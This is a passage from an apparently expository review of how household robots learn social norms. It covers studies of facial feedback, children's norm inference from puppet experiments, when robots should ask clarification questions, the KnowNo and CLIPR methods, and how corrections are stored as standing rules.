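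Politeness can also hide disapproval. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and Cui and colleagues cite research that treats expressions partly as a way to manage social situations. A dinner guest whose plate the robot takes too early may smile to avoid embarrassing Ana. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Parreira and colleagues tested this. Their participants watched in an isolated room or with the researcher out of the room, so they had little reason to be polite.

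### Combining implicit feedback with deliberate feedback

A robot could make up for some of these weaknesses by combining a person's reactions with other evidence. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, tested this with 194 people who played Space Invaders online with two versions of a software teammate. Programs trained on data from the other players predicted which version each person preferred. Simple guessing achieved an F1 score of at most about 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. With survey answers alone, four types of program scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding facial and head movements raised three of them to between 0.54 and 0.56 and lowered the fourth to 0.47. The best score, 0.60, was achieved by also using information about the game.

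The gain from faces is small, and it may be partly due to selection, because Candon reports the best result for each type of program and had many more ways of encoding the data to choose from once she included faces. The survey also asked people how much they liked each teammate's behaviour, so their faces could add little to their answers.

Candon also built a method called PIE, which learns from implicit and explicit feedback together, but its implicit feedback comes from what people do in the task and not from their faces. In her test, a person and a robot make pizzas. The person may press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot does, while the robot also learns from every ingredient the person adds. It looks for the preference weights w that make all this feedback most likely:

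L(w) = Π [ Σ B(s, a) over accepted actions / Σ B(s, a) over accepted and rejected actions ]

B(s, a) = exp(β · (G(s, a) + γ · w · φ(s, a)))

G is how much action a in situation s helps make the pizza, φ describes the features that people may have preferences about, and γ is the weight given to those preferences. β is how consistently the robot expects the person to favour better actions, and can differ between button presses and the person's own actions. When the person adds cheese, the robot treats that action as accepted and everything else the person could have done as rejected. When the person presses the disapproval button, the robot treats its own last action as rejected and all its other options as accepted.

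In simulation, the combined method's estimate of the weights had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for the person's actions alone. With 21 people and a physical robot arm, the errors were 0.85 for the combined method, 1.01 for buttons and 0.91 for actions, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon also calculated how often the robot's choices would have conflicted with the person's preferences, and the rate was slightly lower with the person's actions alone (33%) than with the combined method (36%).

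PIE assumes that the same preferences apply to the person's actions and the robot's. This makes sense for the order of pizza toppings but often fails for norms, which depend on who is acting. For example, the robot may not be allowed to throw away Ana's mug, even though Ana is.

### Privacy and constant observation

A robot that learns from frowns has to watch people's faces all the time, because it can't predict when someone will frown. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use the same technique without people's consent, for example to record their reactions to advertisements or political messages and make the ads and messages more persuasive. Candon asks designers to respect privacy and make sure people know what such a system can do.

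Stiber and colleagues taped off the area around their coffee robot and put up signs saying that the robot recorded anyone who stepped inside. The camera that detected people approaching did not store video. Customers consented on a screen before ordering, and the researchers kept recordings only of those who had also completed a written form. They left passers-by out of the analysis.

These precautions suit a coffee stand because people can walk past it. In a home, Ana lives inside the taped area, and her guests would have to consent at the door. A robot could delete the video and keep only facial measurements, much as the published Shutter recordings include measurements but no images of participants' faces. But months of measurements would still reveal a lot about what upsets Ana. Deleting those too would make the robot worse at reading her. Parreira and colleagues' program was much more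 accurate when it had some of a person's own data, and Candon and colleagues' findings suggest that the robot needs a record of how her reactions change.

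## How children learn norms from a single demonstration

Nobody comments on most of what people do in Ana's kitchen. For example, her flatmate rinses a cup and hangs it on a hook, and nobody says anything. A robot that learns only from corrections can't learn from this, but a three-year-old who saw it might decide that cups go on hooks and tell the next guest so.

Psychologists test whether children readily infer a norm from one demonstration by giving them a chance to object when someone breaks it. A child who hangs her own cup on a hook may just like doing it, but if she tells someone else "It doesn't go there!", she is making a demand on them, as people do when they uphold a norm. The rule-breaker is usually a hand puppet. Children first watch it make obvious mistakes, such as drawing with the wrong end of a pencil, so that they know they may correct it.

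### A puppet that plays the game wrong

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, showed new games to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one game, the children saw an adult get a building block into a gutter at the end of a foam board in two ways, by pushing the block with a small bat and by tilting the board so that the block slid down. In the experimental version, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as a mistake. A puppet, Max, then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control version, the adult presented both ways as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something before he tilted the board.

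Three-year-olds used the language of norms, such as "It does not go like this!", significantly more often when tilting was a mistake. Two-year-olds also objected more in that version, but mostly with plain commands like "Take the stick!" Max did the same thing in both versions, so a preference for the bat cannot explain the difference.

Some children who kept quiet may still have noticed the mistake, so their silence is as hard to interpret as Ana's. Children who had corrected Max more often during the warm-up also protested more during the games, and Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that the others may have been too shy to interfere.

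### Taking away the lesson

The adult in that experiment named the game and pointed out the mistake, which comes close to stating a rule. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed both hints in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. An adult did something with unfamiliar objects without naming the action or calling it right, and Max then got the same result in a different way.

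The 64 three-year-olds were divided equally among four conditions. For half, the adult used the child's name and made eye contact, while for the other half, a stranger acted at a separate table, apparently for his own purposes. In each half, the adult either handled the objects as if he knew what to do with them or looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action on the spot.

Children protested on an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects, and on 1.13 when he seemed to improvise. Whether he had addressed the child made no difference. Of the 32 children who saw the knowing adult, 29 protested at least once, compared with 17 of the 32 who saw the improvising one. Even among children who had copied the action in full, protest was more common after the knowing adult (70% of such tasks on average) than after the improvising one (42%). This comparison helps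 rule out the possibility that children objected only because Max did something different from what they had just done themselves, since they also copied the knowing adult more faithfully.

The children still protested at the improvising adult on more than a quarter of the tasks, perhaps because the warm-up had led them to watch for mistakes. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, checked this by adding accidental actions. In each of two experiments with 48 three-year-olds, an adult took odd items out of a bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pulling an object towards her with a hooked branch. She did it deliberately for the child's benefit, deliberately while sitting apart, or by accident while looking elsewhere ("Oops!"). In the second experiment, the items were junk from a trash bag, so nothing suggested that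 they had a proper use.

| Experiment | What the adult did | Mean tasks with protest (of 4) | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Acted as if the objects were familiar | 2.47 | 62% |
| 2011 | Improvised | 1.13 | 28% |
| 2016, tools | Improvised for the child | 1.56 | 39% |
| 2016, tools | Improvised while sitting apart | 1.13 | 28% |
| 2016, tools | Acted by accident | 0.38 | 9% |
| 2016, junk | Improvised for the child | 0.94 | 23% |
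| 2016, junk | Improvised while sitting apart | 0.81 | 20% |
| 2016, junk | Acted by accident | 0.19 | 5% |

The warm-up cannot explain these results. All the children in the 2016 study had the same warm-up, and if it had only made them critical of Max, they would have objected just as often after an accident.

The 2016 evidence that children need no teaching is weaker than the table suggests. Schmidt and colleagues compared accidents with both kinds of deliberate action combined. A rough t-test on their averages for the adult who sat apart gives t values of about 1.8 in the first experiment and 2.0 in the second, both just short of the usual significance threshold. Two nearly significant results in the same direction are still fair evidence, and the 2011 results agree with them. "Protest" was also a broad category that included telling on Max and showing him the original action. A child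 who showed him the action may only have been trying to help.

Psychologists disagree about how much a puppet experiment can reveal. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, examine what this method can and cannot show about early understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that children learn real norms by taking part in shared life, where people negotiate them. Rakoczy and colleagues had themselves warned that games may be a special case, because a child can understand a game in isolation but needs many other concepts to understand property. Their warning applies to Ana's mug, which is off limits because it belongs to her.

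### What the children were responding to

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that children treat what an adult shows them as general knowledge, instead of one person's doings, when the adult signals teaching by making eye contact or saying the child's name. Butler and Tomasello (2016) report in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization* that four-year-olds draw strong general conclusions from a single demonstration of this kind, for example that all objects of a certain sort are magnetic. But the 2011 experiment counts against the theory as an account of norms, because children protested freely after watching a stranger who ignored them, and less after watching an adult who addressed them but seemed to be improvising.

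Teaching may affect how firmly a child holds a norm. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), 48 three-year-olds saw an adult perform an action, then watched five puppets, one after another, depart from it. Children objected to the first puppet equally often whether or not the adult had taught them the action. With the second puppet, those who had been taught used the language of norms more, on an average of 0.42 out of two tasks compared with 0.13 (p = 0.038). From the third puppet on, the two groups did not differ significantly. Teaching seems to have made children insist on the norm for about one puppet longer, a modest effect from one experiment.

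Two other explanations are that children look for signs that an act is intentional and conventional, and that they are inclined to see norms everywhere. These can work together. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, treat copying as a statistical inference that combines what children already know with new evidence. They studied how children infer which actions cause an effect, but the same reasoning applies to norms.

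Suppose there are ten ways to use an object (the numbers here are invented). A child thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them is the right way, but has no idea which, so she gives each a 3% chance. She expects people to follow a norm 90% of the time if there is one, and to choose at random if there isn't. An adult then deliberately uses the object in way A.

A is the right way: 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027

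Another way is right: 0.27 × 0.1 / 9 = 0.003

There is no right way: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

These add up to 0.1, so the probability that A is the norm rises from 0.03 to 0.27. After one deliberate action, the child is almost as sure of this particular norm as she was beforehand that any norm existed. If the adult also handles the object confidently, and confidence is four times as likely where a norm exists, the probability rises to 0.57. An accident would leave the probability at 0.03 because it is equally likely in all three cases.

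This order matches the experiments, in which children protested most after seeing a confident action, less after an improvised one and little after an accident. The 0.3 corresponds to a child's general readiness to see norms. A child with only this readiness would not know which action to defend. Accidents are especially useful for separating the explanations because a child who saw norms in everything would have defended the accidental action too.

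### Learning from how a group reacts

Nobody in these experiments rewarded or punished anyone before the child spoke up. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) examines what 11-month-olds expect a group to do. In short cartoons, one character knocked two balls together, a second did the same, and the first welcomed it. A third character then either copied them or threw the balls in the air, and the other two either welcomed this or turned away angrily.

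Pupils widen with surprise, and the infants' pupils widened more when the group rejected a character that had conformed or welcomed one that had not (p = 0.019, with about 30 infants). Neither a new action nor an angry face had this effect by itself. Köster and Hepach also predicted that infants would look longer at the unexpected endings, but found no significant difference. They concede that the infants may have linked similarity with approval without thinking that anyone ought to conform. A control test with objects that moved by themselves showed no effect, though it had only one trial per condition and fewer infants.

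If the finding holds up, infants form expectations about disapproval aimed at someone else before they can talk. Li and colleagues' language models learned little from seeing other agents penalized. But the tasks were very different, since the infants did not have to work out an unknown rule or act on it.

In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014) showed 44 three-year-olds videos in which four adults got a toy out of a device in a slow, roundabout way and a fifth used a quicker way. The children preferred to copy the majority whether the group responded to the fifth adult with approval, disapproval or indifference.

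Turner and colleagues conclude that the children gave more weight to what most people do than to what the group approved of. But approval of the quick method makes it permissible without making the slow one wrong, so a child who understood the group's reaction could still have copied the majority. With 11 children in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the reaction.

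### How children narrow a norm

The inference that lets children learn quickly also leads them to wrong conclusions. In the trash-bag experiment, the adult was playing with rubbish and intended no rule, yet some children corrected Max when he didn't do what she had done. Schmidt and colleagues call this promiscuous normativity. It is an extreme case of overgeneralization, because there was no norm to apply to anyone. The children who corrected Max also treated the adult's action as obligatory when it could have been optional.

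Children probably don't infer a norm from every action they see. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the actions in the experiment had no obvious purpose, so children could suppose that the way the adult performed them was what mattered. If the adult had used a branch to reach a biscuit, the children might have concluded only that a branch is useful for reaching.

Children also limit where a norm applies. In another of Rakoczy and colleagues' 2008 experiments, 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which a two-coloured block served as a die that determined when a player could put a block through a hole in a wall. Max then built with the blocks in the ordinary way. The children protested far more when he had said he was going to play than when he had said he would rather build. Two-year-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern in a simpler game. In *Young children's understanding of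 the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) tied a game to one place, so that the ordinary use of an object was a mistake there but fine elsewhere. Butler and colleagues cite that study as evidence that children adjust their enforcement of a norm to the context. In *The early development of the normative mind*, Paulus and Schmidt likewise describe three-year-olds as inferring rules from very little evidence and applying them according to context.

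Disagreement should also lead a child to narrow a norm or abandon it. In the worked example, a second person who deliberately used the object in another way would cut the probability of the norm from 0.57 to 0.13. A child who corrects that person instead treats the different use as a violation. Either response can be reasonable, depending on whether the newcomer is likely to know how the object should be used. The first of Butler and colleagues' five puppets had already got things wrong in the warm-up, so the children had some reason to discount what it did.

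By middle childhood, children can extend a norm in one direction while limiting it in another. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged 9 to 11 a slideshow of an invented "Neighborhood X". One version showed, for example, somebody cleaning off graffiti, and the other showed somebody spraying it. The children then estimated how many people there would do five things, such as recycle or keep a library book forever. They also decided how much of an endowment to share with a child from that neighbourhood.

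The two groups formed very different views of the place, even about the three behaviours the slideshow had not shown. The norms they inferred also predicted how much they shared, although the slides had shown no sharing. But when the researchers later asked for help with a task, the norms of the children's own neighbourhoods best predicted who helped. The children had extended what they learned to many other actions, but hardly at all to other places. Olson and Forbus's program, by contrast, needs separate evidence for every combination of action and place.

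These norms were descriptive (what people do) rather than injunctive (what people should do). Schroeder and colleagues collected the data in 2014 and 2015 from mostly well-off families in the Boston area, and did not preregister their plans.

### What a robot could borrow and what it would lack

Olson and Forbus used the example of the child at the steakhouse to explain how a newcomer reasons about norms, although their program does not learn by watching. Candon's pizza robot infers much as the three-year-olds did when it takes a person's choice of one ingredient as a rejection of the others. Tan and colleagues' robot has the opposite default and treats any action as allowed until somebody forbids it.

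The experiments with children suggest that a robot could treat a deliberate, confident action as modest evidence of a norm, ignore accidents, and follow the norm itself without imposing it on anyone else. If it wrongly concludes that cups belong on hooks, it will misplace a few cups, but it would do more harm by telling off guests, as the children told off Max.

A child, however, belongs to the group she is watching, so when she learns how "we" do something, the norm normally applies to her too. A robot cannot assume that the norms it observes apply to it. If Ana's friends hug her when they arrive, a child who lives there may learn to do the same, but a robot probably should not.

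Children also care about belonging. *Young children enforce social norms* attributes their corrections of others mainly to a growing identification with their cultural group and a wish to preserve its ways. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, similarly argue that norms align individuals with their group. Turner and colleagues add that people copy others partly to be accepted by them. This gives children a reason to get norms right and to abandon false ones. Butler and colleagues note that a child who keeps enforcing a norm nobody shares risks anything from a mild rebuke to ostracism by her peers. A robot faces no comparable risk unless its designers build in a penalty.

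Children also bring a great deal of earlier learning to a single demonstration. A three-year-old has spent her life among adults who, according to Schmidt and colleagues (2011), expect children to do things the right way and are "ready with sanctions" if they do not. In the worked example, she would get the 0.3 from that experience, along with the idea that confident handling is a sign of a norm. A robot has to get such expectations from its designers, from text or from its own experience, and they may not suit Ana's kitchen.

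Children also get corrected after the demonstration. A child who announces that cups go on hooks will soon hear that they can go in the cupboard as well. A robot that quietly hangs them up gives nobody a reason to object. This avoids bothering the guests, but the robot's mistakes also go uncorrected. To get the same help as the child, it would have to tell Ana what it had concluded.

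## Questions that settle how far a rule reaches

If the robot tells Ana what it has concluded, she still has to notice any mistake. The robot can instead ask a clarification question, about what she meant or which situations her rule covers, before it does anything wrong. Appelgren and Lascarides's block-stacking agent, for example, asks its teacher questions. But each question interrupts someone, so the robot has to decide whether to ask and which question to choose.

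### How much an answer tells the robot

After Ana first rebuked the robot, over the red mug, it assigned a probability of about 0.311 to each of "this mug", "Ana's things" and "red things", and about 0.033 to each of "any mug" and "anything". Suppose the robot can now ask one question and Ana answers truthfully.

The usual unit for measuring an answer is the bit. One bit is what a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely, as with the toss of a fair coin. The more confidently the robot can predict the answer, the less it expects to learn. If each candidate rule implies a definite yes or no, the expected information is

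I = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the answer is no.

The robot might ask, "May I throw away Ana's plate?" Only "Ana's things" and "anything" forbid that, so p is 0.311 + 0.033 = 0.344:

I = 0.344 × 1.54 + 0.656 × 0.61 ≈ 0.93 bits

It might also ask, "May I throw away an unowned mug?" If the mug isn't red, only "any mug" and "anything" forbid that, so p is 0.066:

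I = 0.066 × 3.93 + 0.934 × 0.10 ≈ 0.35 bits

The robot would learn less from the second question, because it could almost infer the answer from Ana's silence over the blue mug. If she answers no to the first question, the probability of "Ana's things" rises to 0.90. The rebuke over the plate raised it only to 0.82, because rebukes can be mistaken. The robot also had to reach for the plate to get that rebuke.

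An open question such as "Why not?" could resolve all 1.90 bits of the robot's uncertainty if Ana's answer identifies one of the five rules. She could also name a rule that isn't on the list, which no yes-or-no question would reveal. But the robot has to understand her answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), which tests six current models on when to ask, reports that asking helps much less unless the person answers in the robot's own vocabulary.

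### The kinds of question people prefer

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question. A label query asks whether a particular action is right, as the plate question does. A demonstration query asks the teacher to show the robot an example. A feature query asks whether some aspect of the task matters, such as "Can I pour salt from any height?"

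The Georgia Tech researchers first had people play the part of a robot learning a simple task. Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well* reports that about 82% of the questions these people asked were feature queries. Other participants then taught Simon, a physical humanoid robot, and rated its questions. Georgia Tech reports that 72% called feature queries the smartest. This doesn't show which kind people find easiest to answer, since a question can sound smart and still be hard. A feature query such as "Does it matter how high I pour from?" may need more thought than "Is this right?"

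For Ana's robot, both kinds of question give almost the same amount of information. "Does it matter whose it is?" is a feature query, and only "Ana's things" implies a yes, so it gives about 0.90 bits, compared with 0.93 for the question about the plate. The feature query has the advantage that Ana can answer it without thinking about plates, and in answering she mentions the property the rule depends on.

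### When a question is worth the interruption

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), compared a robot that asked a question at every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that asked only when the teacher invited it to. A robot that maximized information would keep asking, but *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* summarizes their user studies as showing that constant questions make for an undesirable interaction.

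The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask only when the expected information exceeds a threshold based on how disruptive the interruption would be. If the threshold is 0.5 bits, the robot should ask about the plate but not the unowned mug.

Measuring a question's value in bits, however, leaves out how much a mistake would matter. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the older idea that a question's value is the improvement its answer makes to later decisions. *CATWAY* (2026) gives robots a condition of this kind, under which asking is the best choice only if the answer is expected to reduce the cost of the decision by more than the cost of the question.

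Suppose the robot loses 10 points for throwing away something Ana wants to keep and 1 point for needlessly leaving something on the table. Without asking, it should leave the plate, with an expected loss of 0.656 × 1 ≈ 0.66 points, and throw away the unowned mug, with an expected loss of 0.066 × 10 ≈ 0.66 points. A truthful answer about either object would save the robot the same 0.66 points, although the question about the plate yields nearly three times as many bits. This calculation covers only the current decision. The answer about the plate would also help with Ana's books and shoes, so bits may be the better guide when the robot is learning a rule it will use for months.

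The cost of an interruption also changes over time. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a cooking robot for which a question is expensive just after the previous one and becomes cheaper at a steady rate:

C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · t / T

Here t is the time since the last question, and after time T the cost stays at C_min. The robot asks when

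H > C(t) · log n

where H is its uncertainty about the person's goal and n is the number of goals it considers plausible. For the five rules, H is 1.90 bits and log₂ 5 is 2.32, so the robot would ask once C(t) fell below about 0.82.

This condition compares the penalty for asking with the robot's total uncertainty, not with how much its best question would reduce that uncertainty. A very uncertain robot could therefore interrupt Ana with a question that hardly helps. Ghose and colleagues choose questions by expected information, but simplify the calculation by treating all answers as equally likely. That would put the plate question at 1.05 bits, more than any yes-or-no answer can provide, and the mug question at 0.60. Their method still made significantly fewer mistakes than the alternatives tested in cooking tasks, which were simulated except for a small real-world trial.

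Benchmarks also penalize questions, sometimes implicitly. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right gets 0.5, the same as a robot that never asks and is right half the time. That scoring may be tolerable for fetching tools, but Ana would surely rather answer the questions than lose half of what she wants to keep.

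Current models don't reliably weigh the burden of a question on their own. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* raised the stated penalty for a question from 1 to 10. The best policy was to stop asking at about 5.3, but none of the six models adjusted how often it asked to match. Describing the person may work better than stating a number. *LHAW* (2026), a test of software agents, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was working either for a supervisor or for an executive whose time was costly. With the executive, each question contributed more to the task (0.13% compared with 0.09%), but the agent reached only 56% of the checkpoints, compared with 64.9% for the supervisor.

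### KnowNo and its guarantee

All these calculations need probabilities, but a language model's confidence is often misplaced. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that corrects for this. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

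Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and the robot keeps every option that meets the threshold of 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

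To set q beforehand, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios, labelled the right action in each, and recorded how far the model's confidence in that action fell short of 1. If the robot may fail in a fraction ε of cases, q is roughly the value that 1 − ε of these shortfalls fall at or below. For example, if ε is 0.15 and 85% of the shortfalls are 0.8 or less, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2.

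The right action is then in the set in at least 1 − ε of new scenarios, and the robot either carries it out or asks the person, who identifies it. This holds even with a poor model, though the robot has to ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

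The guarantee depends on four assumptions. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, which would stop being true if a flatmate moved in with habits the robot had never encountered. The person must answer faithfully. The text given to the model must describe all the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out what it plans. The last two matter in practice. When a physical robot cleared a counter in an office kitchen, 87% of its plans were right but it completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target.

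The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that is right in 85% of all scenarios could be wrong every time the object belongs to a guest. Meeting the guarantee can also require many questions. A physical robot arm sorted toy food according to partly hidden preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help, but it asked in 92% of the trials. A simpler method without the guarantee asked in all of them.

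More recent work mostly tries to make robots ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets of options while keeping the guarantee. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model list what the person might intend, give each intention a probability, and use that list to work out how confident it is in each action. This made the robot ask less often, and it is close to how Ana's robot uses its five rules.

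*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the statistical assumption behind KnowNo is less plausible in tasks with many steps, where one action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues had partly dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, using the model's lowest confidence in a right action in each sequence. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead tests the threshold for asking on complete runs of a task and counts how many fail.

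A more basic limitation for learning norms is that KnowNo asks which action to take now and does not turn the answer into a rule. If Ana told it to leave the red mug, it could ask her about the same mug again the next day.

### Turning answers into written rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a method that does keep the answers as rules. The software chooses among listed actions in written scenarios, and Hyk and Saisubramanian did not test it on a robot. CLIPR learns preferences, but the same steps could be applied to a household norm.

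CLIPR starts with about ten example requests that each have several acceptable responses. A language model looks for a difference between the responses that the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about it. It keeps asking until it determines that it has enough information or reaches a limit of ten questions in the simulated tests and five in the study with people. Then it writes a numbered list of rules and uses them for later decisions.

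After that, CLIPR may ask again only if its accuracy falls unusually far below its average. It adopts a revised list of rules only if the new list does at least as well as the old on the decisions CLIPR has handled since the last revision.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE, which asks open-ended questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, and CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections. One of their three simulated tests used *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen instructions on which other researchers had tried KnowNo. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preferences. For the simulated tests, it includes only the better of two versions of CIPHER.

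| Test | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER | No information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: AmbiK | 83.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 50.3 |
| Simulated: tidying a house | 47.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 28.0 |
| Simulated: fetching objects | 67.1 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 30.8 |
| 30 people: familiar situations | 84.0 | 69.5 | 61.4 | not tested |
| 30 people: unfamiliar situations | 87.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 | not tested |

The last row matters most for scope because it covers situations unlike the examples. CLIPR's lead over GATE in that row was not statistically significant. All three methods did better in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so the unfamiliar situations were probably easier. Writing rules down seems to have helped, but these results are weak evidence that it helps a program apply them more widely.

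The rules can also differ from the user's answers. In a published excerpt, the program asks whether the user likes a drink with a meal to be hot or cold, and the user answers, "Cold, always." The resulting rule is to serve all drinks cold. The user also says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which the program records as "after lunch". Both rules may be broader than the user intended, yet 96.7% of participants agreed that their rules represented their preferences accurately. People reading a list of rules may check whether each one fits their preferences but not which situations it covers.

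CLIPR's low question count also leaves out some of the user's effort. The method assumes that the user accepts or corrects every decision, because it uses those responses to measure its accuracy, but Ana would not do that for every cup. The check on revisions also let through 8 of the 33 it considered when a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers.

### Questions that weaken a norm

Besides interrupting people, a question can suggest that the robot is willing to do what it asks about. To study this, Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a physical Pepper robot in a laboratory. The first video made clear that one of two computers was running an experiment. Participants then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer and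 how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

In the second video, half of the participants saw a person tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether it should knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over". Everyone then answered the two questions again.

Compared with the "inspect" group, participants who heard the robot ask which computer to knock over shifted towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation, both in their own view and in the view they attributed to the robot. The Bayes factors were about 310 and 331, meaning the results were that many times more probable if the videos had different effects than if they did not. Participants had started firmly against knocking over a computer, with an average rating between about 1.8 and 2.6.

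Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's command, rather than the robot's question, might have caused the shift, since everyone who heard the command also heard the question. Their next experiment, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022), removed this difficulty by showing all 80 participants a person telling Pepper to steal "the cash box" and varying the robot's reply. Half saw the robot ask whether it should steal the green one or the red one. The other half saw it reply that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden.

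Participants who heard the question rated stealing as more permissible than those who heard the refusal (Bayes factor 18.7), and were much more likely to think the robot saw nothing wrong with it (Bayes factor about 12,900). The command was the same for everyone, so the robot's reply must have made the difference. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it. Both experiments measured opinions minutes after a short video, and neither shows that people later behaved differently.

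The refusal came from a program that Jackson and Williams added to DIARC. When a command is ambiguous, the program simulates each interpretation and checks whether it is permissible and feasible. If several pass, the robot asks only about those. If only one passes, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and carries it out. If none pass, the robot explains why. In a simulated demonstration with a fragile vase and a plastic one, the robot was forbidden to handle the fragile vase. When a person asked for "the vase", it fetched the plastic one without asking which they meant.

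Later work has focused on how to word such a refusal. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) recommends rejecting an improper command clearly instead of asking about it. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) studied commands that were both wrong and physically difficult, and concluded that the robot should consistently mention the norm. *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 online participants, found that people prefer direct, formal replies whose severity matches the offence, and find hints irritating or uncanny.

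The check in DIARC compares each interpretation with prohibitions the robot already has. Ana's robot can't rely on it when asking about scope, because it doesn't yet know whether the action is forbidden. The wording of the question may help, though. "Which plate should I throw away?" implies that throwing one away is acceptable, as the robot's questions in both experiments did, while "May I throw away Ana's plate?" leaves that open. "I'll leave your mug alone. Is that because it's yours?" goes further, because it affirms the prohibition before asking how far it reaches. It's a reasonable guess that the last two would do less harm, but neither experiment tested questions like them.

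## How robots with language models store corrections as rules

Suppose Ana answers the robot's question about her mug with "Yes. Don't throw my things away unless I've said you can." She will expect the robot to remember this next week, in another room. A language model doesn't automatically carry a conversation over to the next task, so the robot's software has to save her answer and retrieve it when it's relevant. A standing rule is a rule that a robot or software agent stores after a correction and applies in later tasks.

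### Where a correction can get lost

The robot first has to recognise Ana's remark as a correction, or it will store nothing. Then it has to decide whether the remark applies only this time or from now on. "Leave that" may refer only to a plate she is still eating from. If the robot decides wrongly, it will either discard a lasting rule or treat a temporary request as permanent.

Next the robot writes the rule, including a trigger that specifies when it applies. A summary could easily drop "unless I've said you can", and the robot would then refuse to throw out Ana's old newspapers even when she asked. The robot also has to file the rule where it can find it later. If it files the rule under "clearing the kitchen table", it may not find it while tidying the bedroom. When the robot does retrieve the rule, the language model still has to follow it. If Ana changes her mind, the robot has to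 find the old rule and revise it, or it will have two contradictory rules.

If each of the six steps up to following the rule worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would obey Ana in only about 74% of cases (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

### Keeping corrections as text

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced DROC, which used the language model GPT-4 for most of these steps on a physical robot arm. In the paper's example, a person tells the robot to put scissors in a closed drawer. When the robot reaches for the scissors, the person tells it to open the drawer first. GPT-4 classifies this as a correction to the plan rather than only to a movement, as "a bit to the right" would be. It then changes the plan and records a fact that could be useful again, in this case that the robot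 can hold only one thing at a time.

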